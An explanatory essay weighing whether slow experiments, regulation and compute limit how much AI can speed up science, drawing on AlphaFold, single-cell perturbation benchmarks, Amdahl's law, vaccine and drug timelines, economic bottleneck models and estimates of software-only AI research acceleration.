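The predictions also don't completely replace new measurements. Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with X-ray data in 2023 and found that even some very confident predictions had parts in the wrong place. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses. A scientist who starts from a nearly correct shape can interpret her X-ray data much faster, so the prediction saves work even when she still does the experiment.

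The AI in Kelly's peptide scenario solves protein folding in a few hours. If such a system had existed in 2008, it would have had only about 50,000 measured structures to learn from. Nobody knows whether a better learner could have managed with those, but researchers have since trained networks similar to AlphaFold on much smaller samples of AlphaFold's training data, with surprisingly good results. So DeepMind probably didn't need all 170,000 structures it used, but it did need many of them. No one could have trained AlphaFold on the seven structures the Protein Data Bank opened with.

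### Predicting what a cell will do

Biologists would like to do for whole cells what AlphaFold did for proteins. In a typical experiment, they turn one gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make nearly 200 million possible pairs, too many to test in even one type of cell. Several groups have built foundation models, large networks trained on measurements from millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the results instead.

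Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately crude rules. One dataset came from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The crude rule just added the two separate effects:

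activity with A and B = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity,

with all activities on a logarithmic scale. Every one of the deep models had a substantially larger error than this sum.

Adding the effects of single genes can already save some experiments. Measurements of 100 single genes yield predictions for 4,950 pairs, and most of the predicted changes are about right. But biologists are especially interested in the exceptions, where two genes together do something that neither gene's separate effect would suggest. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of these among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. Adding the single-gene effects misses all of them by definition, and the deep models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change.

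The researchers also tested how well the models predicted the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in the training data. None of the deep learning models consistently beat a rule that predicts the average effect of all the alterations in the training data. A simple linear model did, after training on gene-alteration experiments in a different type of cell. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little, so the experimental data was more useful even though there was much less of it.

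The study used only four datasets, all from cell lines with unusual genetics, and ran the models mostly with default settings, limits that its authors acknowledge. But other groups have found much the same. At the drug company Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also beat the leading deep models with a simple baseline, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* (2025) found that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on four datasets for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

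Defenders of the deep models reply that these comparisons use the wrong measures. *VCBench* (2026) notes that measures tailored to the effect of each alteration can reveal advantages that overall error hides. The choice of measure matters because if an alteration changes 100 genes out of 10,000, a forecast of no change is right about 99% of the genes but useless to a biologist. However, a stricter measure can also make the models look worse. *The Delta Gap* (2026) argues that the task is far harder than high overall correlations imply. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that every model it tested could reproduce a cell's general pattern of activity, but that all of them predicted the changes only modestly well on the largest dataset. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, considers the question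 still open.

On one dataset in the harmonised benchmark, the model that best predicted which genes would respond, and by how much, was built on written descriptions of what genes do. This is some evidence against Kelly's claim that no intelligence could work out how the body functions by reading the literature. Reading evidently provides some of the missing knowledge, though far from all of it.

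More experiments of the right kind may improve the predictions, as they did for proteins. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) describes a model trained on many different gene and drug experiments, which predicted the results of experiments it had not seen better than several earlier methods. But after over 1,200 teams submitted predictions to a competition run by the nonprofit Arc Institute, its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that such models did not yet consistently beat simpler methods. The institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a much harder task. Entrants must predict the effects of turning genes down in six cell lines, given only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of the genes. Success would be strong evidence that data from some cells can replace experiments on others.

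A model that is sometimes wrong can still save experiments if its users can tell which predictions to trust. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that one widely used design predicted the effect of altering the gene RPL6 accurately and that of SNAPC5 poorly, with input from any of three foundation models. Reliability fell smoothly as a gene became less similar to those altered in the training data. A laboratory can estimate that similarity beforehand, so it could accept the predictions for the most similar genes and run experiments only on the rest.

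### When a simulation can replace an experiment

AlphaFold and the cell models learn patterns from past results. A simulation instead starts from rules about how the parts behave and calculates what follows. Kelly objected that scientists must check a simulation at the pace of the real process. *Think Twice* answers that they need to do this only once for each part of a model. Engineers, for example, no longer test the laws of mechanics whenever they design a bridge.

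Since the United States stopped test explosions of nuclear weapons in 1992, it has assessed its ageing stockpile largely with simulations and smaller experiments. This is possible because scientists understand the physics well and can compare the simulations with records of over 1,000 earlier explosions. The simulations would be less trustworthy for a weapon unlike any the country has tested. A simulation can replace an experiment if scientists know the rules that govern the system, can measure the starting conditions, have enough computing power to run it, and have checked its results in similar cases. Problems in biology and materials science often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

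Sometimes the obstacle is chaos, which makes tiny errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Astronomers can calculate the planets' positions thousands of years ahead, but the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Each tenfold improvement in the initial measurement extends the forecast by only ten million years. Chaos affects averages less, which is why climate scientists can estimate the typical weather of a future decade even though they can't forecast any particular day in it.

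The amount of computation required is a separate obstacle, even where the rules are known perfectly. Describing the exact quantum state of n interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. Fifty particles need about a million billion numbers, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work well for many materials and badly for some of the most interesting ones.

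Simulating the movements of whole atoms by ordinary mechanics takes much less computing, but each step can cover only about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one second of a cell's life takes 500 trillion steps. Each step depends on the one before, so extra computers can share the work within a step but can't run the steps at the same time. A machine that completed a million steps per second would need about 16 years to simulate that second. *Think Twice* expects a superintelligence with much better computers to run such simulations for a while, extract rules of thumb from them, and then use those instead. This is a reasonable hope, since scientists already work this way, but somebody has to test the rules against real cells.

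For cells and ageing, the worst obstacle is usually that nobody knows what to put into the simulation. Suppose a biologist has a model of a cell with 20 possible interactions between its proteins, and doesn't know which of them occur. That leaves 2²⁰, or just over a million, versions of the model. A fast computer could run them all, but the output wouldn't show which version matches the real cell. To find out, she needs at least 20 yes-or-no results from the laboratory if every version is equally likely, by the same arithmetic as with the blood samples.

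The simulations could still help her get close to that minimum. She could search them for an experiment that makes the cells multiply in half the versions and die in the other half. Running it on real cells would eliminate half a million versions, though she would have to wait for the cells to multiply or die.

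## How much a slow experiment slows the whole project

A biologist who has found the most informative experiment still has to wait for her cells to multiply or die. How much the wait matters depends on its share of the project's total time. Faster thinking could shorten the project a great deal if the cells need a week and everything else takes a year, but it could hardly help if those times were reversed. Evaluating the pace claim, that physical processes often limit the speed of innovation, therefore requires estimates of how much of a project's time is spent waiting on them.

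### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on machines with many processors. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors do nothing for them. If a share p of the work runs s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Here 1 − p is the time the unchanged part still takes, and p/s is what remains of the accelerated part.

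Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of clinical trials and four of other work, such as choosing a target and designing a molecule. Then p, the fraction of the time that AI can shorten, is 0.4. If AI does the other work ten times as fast, those four years shrink to about five months and the whole project runs 1.56 times as fast. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes six years, which is only 1.67 times as fast.

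| Share of the project that AI can speed up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Research that would take people forty years can therefore shrink to eight only if no more than eight of those years are unavoidable waiting. Kelly doesn't say what share of the time is unavoidable waiting in any of his examples.

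The calculation also assumes that only one project matters, that it succeeds, and that the slow part cannot get any shorter. None of these assumptions is quite true in drug development.

A company with enough AI researchers could start a hundred drug projects instead of ten. Each would still spend six years in trials, but ten times as many drugs would come out at the end. *Think Twice* counts such parallel work as a way to speed up research, though the first drug would arrive no sooner. The trials would also need ten times as many patients, doctors and hospital beds, which AI does not supply.

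Better candidates could save more time. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Imagine a company that tests one candidate at a time, gives up on a bad one after three years and needs six years to prove a good one. If each candidate has a chance q of working, the company should expect (1 − q)/q failures before its first success. At one in ten, that means nine failures and 33 years in total. If better reasoning raised the chance to one in two, the company would expect one failure and nine years in total, which is 3.7 times as fast even though each trial takes just as long. Real companies test several candidates at once, so some of the benefit would be lower costs rather than saved time. The ten-year example leaves out the benefit of avoiding failures because it counts only the project that worked.

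Finally, a new measure can shorten the trial itself. Early trials of HIV drugs counted illnesses and deaths. In the 1990s researchers established that the amount of virus in a patient's blood predicted both, which let them judge a drug within months. But such substitutes can mislead. Doctors in the 1980s gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, since irregular heartbeats predict sudden death. A trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Researchers therefore have to check each new measure against the outcome it stands for, which may take years unless old medical records already contain both.

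### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists in China released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, a trial with 30,000 people began on 27 July, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the sequence's release and authorisation, so by Amdahl's law, an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have sped up the project by about 0.6%.

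Even those two days relied on years of earlier laboratory work. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. The thinking was fast because the experiments had come first, which is good evidence for Kelly.

Parallel work could have shortened only part of the other 340 days. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted infections from two weeks after the second. Skipping those six weeks would have meant changing the vaccine's schedule. The researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers caught the virus. Their first analysis, in November, used 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. A trial twice as large would have collected those cases in roughly half the time. Researchers could also have infected volunteers on purpose, but many thought this too dangerous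 while doctors had no reliable treatment. The regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data on half the participants. People chose that rule, but it reflects how long side effects can take to appear.

Vaccines usually take many years to develop, but the first COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months for reasons other than faster biology. Companies overlapped phases of testing that normally follow one another, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was also spreading widely, so trials quickly recorded the infections they needed to test the vaccines.

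### Rentosertib

AI did much of the early work on rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, AI found both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The developer, Insilico Medicine, says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule worth preparing for human trials, a stage that often takes several years.

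BioWorld reported the drug's move into Phase II trials in July 2023. The first trial had 71 patients, divided among a placebo and three dosing schedules. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a full breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

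This is encouraging, because the disease normally makes lung capacity fall. But each group had only about 18 people, so chance could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a Phase III trial on 7 July 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, so even the first patient cannot finish before summer 2027. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, writes that the company's chief executive told reporters the drug would be the only one of its kind if it outperformed standard care and changed the course of the disease. Because the trial compares the drug with a placebo, it may not show whether the drug outperforms standard care.

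Three years passed between the move into Phase II and the start of Phase III, but the early trial measured the drug's effect on breathing over only 12 weeks, about 8% of that time. The company presumably spent much of the rest recruiting patients, analysing results, dealing with regulators and raising money. It saved time by skipping an intermediate trial. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* describes the company's plan to go straight to Phase III in China. Skipping the trial was a business decision, not the result of better reasoning about molecules, and it makes the large trial more likely to fail.

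Rentosertib therefore fits the ten-year example fairly well, with a short design stage followed by years of testing. It can't show whether AI picks better candidates, because a single drug provides almost no evidence about a success rate.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to estimate how much a very capable AI could speed up science. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The system has no body, but it can order materials, control laboratory robots and direct human staff.

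Amodei borrows the economic concept of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains little from another pilot. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence helps with a particular task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits and suggests that most of them will weaken.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What might weaken it |
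|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take a fixed time to respond | Tests in a dish that replace tests on live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little collider data to choose between theories | Better instruments, or faster construction of a larger collider |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system | In biology, tools that isolate one effect from thousands of others |
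| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

The cell and the collider are also Kelly's two main examples. Amodei accepts what Kelly says about them but still predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing or better microscopes. He thinks more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast, for several reasons. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody expected much of. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could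 pursue them in parallel. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists first saw the repeated DNA in 1987, but they needed experiments to confirm, in 2007, that it belonged to an immune system. It took them until 2011 to identify one of the RNA molecules that the usual editing tool depends on. A better thinker in 1987 might have planned those experiments sooner but would still have needed them. Amodei's other reasons are more persuasive, although a scientist may also make repeated discoveries because early success brings her money and equipment.

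Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold acceleration because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and new equipment need a certain number of attempts, each of which takes time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is also an average of 100 per year. His position makes sense if each line of research has a fixed minimum delay and AI can pursue a very large number of lines at once. Speeding up any one project tenfold would require waiting to take up no more than a tenth of its original duration, but his forecast is about total progress and does not depend on that.

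He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb shows why this matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs about

16 / d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the typical variation between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group. A drug four times as effective needs 25. Smaller trials are faster to recruit for and cheaper to run. They don't let researchers observe each patient for less time, however, if the disease itself takes a year to progress.

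Amodei thinks a drug could go through the whole process in about a year. He says the Covid vaccines arguably deserved approval in about two months rather than nine. That would have been very hard with an ordinary trial, because giving the doses and waiting for immunity alone took six weeks. Approval that fast would have required deliberately infecting participants, or approving the vaccines based on antibody levels before anyone had shown that they prevented disease.

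### Faster or slower than Amodei expects

Some of Amodei's critics think he is too cautious because he gives no good reason for AI to stop just above the level of the best scientists. They argue that far more capable systems could design robots or molecular machines to run experiments much faster. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people suppose because other limits will matter more as intelligence grows. The critics have a good case when slow equipment or scarce staff causes the delay, but a weaker one when the researcher wants to know what happens to a human body over ten years.

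Other critics think progress will be slower than Amodei forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* agrees with much of his essay but considers human imperfections and current laws and institutions stronger constraints than he does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They class electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. As Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, explains, they divide a technology's progress into three stages. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the adoption of that tool by law firms throughout the profession is diffusion. Even a rapid series of inventions can therefore affect the world slowly.

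Narayanan argues in a set of slides that every stage has its own speed limit. He notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He compares this with the electrification of factories. Early owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because a system such as a driverless car has to learn from use on real roads.

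This claim is also about pace, but it differs slightly from Kelly's, because a law firm that takes five years to change its habits isn't waiting for a physical process. AI also won't necessarily spread at the speed electric motors did, since it needs much less new equipment in an office than they did in a factory. Programmers, for example, have adopted it very quickly. A 2026 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow found that over 70% of developers used AI every day.

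*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The objection to the label is fair, because effects that start gradually can either speed up or stay gradual, but it doesn't show that they will speed up.

### Weak links in the economy

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies William Baumol's observation that industries that become very productive, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that are hard to improve take up more of it. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and difficult to improve.

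How strongly one input limits the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose AI multiplies one input by A and everything else stays the same. In the standard model, output rises by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight θ is roughly the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula turns into Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. For any σ below 1, even an unlimited amount of the improved input raises output by a factor of only

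(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With θ = 0.4, that maximum is 1.67 when σ is 0.5 and 1.19 when σ is 0.25. If σ is 1 or more, there is no maximum, because enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the American economy with σ well below 1, so that the scarcest task, which they call a weak link, caps total output. In their account, automation has driven growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

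The model's forecasts vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti call one of its measurements "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated and when.

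Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide what to calculate. This illustrates a weak link well, but it does not show that the link is permanent, because an AI that also chose the calculation would remove it.

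That possibility accounts for much of the disagreement over growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the dispute to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth at 30% a year or more by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner. The formula can't be used to settle the disagreement, because it gives the effect of a bottleneck that remains, but people have to estimate for themselves how long it will remain.

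### Bottlenecks without a laboratory

Software developers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so if physical processes were the only serious bottleneck, faster programming should lead to a similar increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using data on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task unsupervised. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all these tools. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they become part of the shared code.

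| Measure | Amount after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human work needed at the next, which means more code is of little use without more people to check it, combine it and decide what to release.

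They also found that the number of new apps in four marketplaces has risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch has not. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience, and the data don't show which. A separate analysis, *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026), found that new software packages now receive more updates in their first year than older ones did, but that the rise began in 2019, before modern AI coding tools.

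Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a release can contain more improvements than before. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so other differences between the groups may have affected the estimates. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap between 17.3 and 1.3.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. They reached that goal in the tenth month, when the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

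The company responded mainly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable ones.

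He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. For example, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But such measures can miss faults that appear only months later, and the company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on spending for AI tools. Still, the case shows that an organisation can ease a bottleneck by changing its rules. The company decided it could do without some reviews, and it may or may not have been right.

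### Delays set by nature and delays set by people

One way to tell these delays apart is to ask whether each would remain if money were unlimited and everyone involved agreed at once. A comet would still take just as long to return, but the wait for a code reviewer would mostly disappear.

By this test, natural processes took up little of some projects that look slow. In GPT-5's six-month project with the robot laboratory in Boston, the 20-hour reactions would have taken only five days if all the mixtures in each round had reacted at the same time. Six weeks of Moderna's eleven-month vaccine project were unavoidable. These figures are minimums, since real organisations also need time for recruiting, shipping and repairs, but such projects could still go much faster before biology becomes the main obstacle.

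The two kinds of delay often occur together. Rentosertib's Phase III trial lasts 52 weeks partly because regulators want convincing evidence and partly because lung scarring develops slowly. Regulators could accept a shorter trial, but they would know less about whether the benefit lasts. A more sensitive measure of scarring might give them the same confidence sooner, and AI could plausibly help find one.

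Delays that people set are not always easier to remove than physical ones. An AI can design a better trial, but it can't compel a regulator to accept the design or a patient to enrol. During the pandemic, governments showed they could remove years of delay when they badly wanted to, but they have not done the same for most other diseases. Kelly is right that "the world" often sets the pace if he includes regulators, investors and overworked reviewers. His example of the slow cell suggests he means only physical processes, in which case the claim holds for fewer projects.

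Ageing is the clearest case of a slow experiment slowing the whole project. Amodei thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he adds in a footnote that people may not know by then whether it has worked. No change in the rules would let a researcher see today whether a treated 60-year-old will reach 150. She would need a reliable early sign of slower ageing, and she could fully trust that sign only after some people had lived long enough to confirm it.

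## Whether AI research can accelerate on existing hardware

A researcher can test whether a change improves a language model by training one version with the change and one without, then comparing them. Her experiments are computations, so she doesn't have to wait for a disease to progress or people to age. If an AI could do her job, it might improve the software it runs on, then use the better software to find further improvements, without any new chips. Software-only progress matters more in AI research than in any other field, because an AI that got better at AI research could also get better at chemistry or engineering.

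### How better software supplies more researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI research could accelerate on existing hardware in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Suppose a future AI can do all the work of human AI researchers, and a company's chips can run 10,000 copies of it. If the copies find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run 20,000 copies, which all look for the next improvement. But that improvement is usually harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

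Software efficiency here means how little computing an AI needs to reach a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research work anyone has ever put into the problem. The effect on the pace of progress follows in four steps:

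1. To double software efficiency once more, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
3. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, because labour grows with software efficiency.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh would take less than two, and if r never fell, an infinite number of doublings would fit into 55 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point, but many doublings could happen first. If r is 0.8, progress continues but keeps slowing down, with each doubling taking 1.19 times as long as the one before and the eleventh taking almost three years.

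Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. One way to estimate r is to compare how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has roughly tripled every year, and they list several estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, which imply very different values of r.

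| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Initial training, general estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 |

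The higher figures include what developers do after the initial training on text, which has become a larger source of progress. They are probably more relevant to current models but less certain, because companies have published little about the computing they have used since 2024.

The simple formula also leaves out several things that would slow the process. It assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, although they often duplicate each other's work. It puts no limit on speedups, but a program that already runs at half its chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed. It also applies only once AI has taken over all of the research. The growth in effort behind the table came from buying chips as well as hiring people, whereas extra AI researchers on existing hardware would bring no extra chips for experiments.

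### Computing power as the laboratory

Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest went into experiments. If a company multiplied its research staff by a thousand and bought no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power to test ideas with.

The effect on progress depends on how easily a research company can replace computing power with labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company should increase its computing per employee by σ%. A large increase suggests that labour and computing can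 easily replace each other.

The baseline model gave a σ of about 2.6, which means that a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. The alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that researchers need to run experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so each experiment costs more as those models grow. It gave a σ of about −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no amount of extra thinking can replace a missing experiment.

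Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace people. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments at close to full size became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them.

The choice of model affects whether the feedback loop can accelerate progress. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in Eth and Davidson's formula. If σ is below 1, chips cap research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one considerably easier to find. In that case, a fixed team of people would also make accelerating progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

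The data can't show which model is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year suggests that experiments used about nine times as much computing as the final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would matter only if the ratio changed over time, and nobody knows whether it did.

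The assumption is a particular problem for the alternative model, because it fixes the number of near-full-size experiments at the same level in every year. That model explains 98% of the variation in the data, but this is not evidence for it, because it uses training computing to explain a quantity that the researchers had calculated from training computing. The baseline result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would mean that chips are a bottleneck, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to show that they are.

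One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can experiment on small models and predict how large ones will behave. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. Human researchers already do this, so it will speed up AI research only if AI becomes better at choosing small experiments or extrapolating from them.

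Some improvements also hardly show up in small models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms have helped the largest models much more than small ones. They illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips. They add that researchers may have found this kind of improvement because their employers kept buying chips. A company with a fixed supply would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on it, and nobody has had to try very hard.

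AI research can shorten its own experiments. Unlike a study of ageing cells, a training run takes less time when the software improves. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. A company could use the time saved to run more experiments of the same size. In practice, companies have used it to train more capable models, and Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not change how many full-size experiments fit into a given research budget. The savings therefore help most with questions that researchers can answer using models of today's ability.

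We would learn more from an experiment than from further analysis of old budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would help very little, computing power is already close to being a bottleneck.

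### What the companies' figures show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers internal evidence instead. For example, the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, because most of a gain in code can disappear before release, as it did for the GitHub developers. Anthropic has run into the same problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code.

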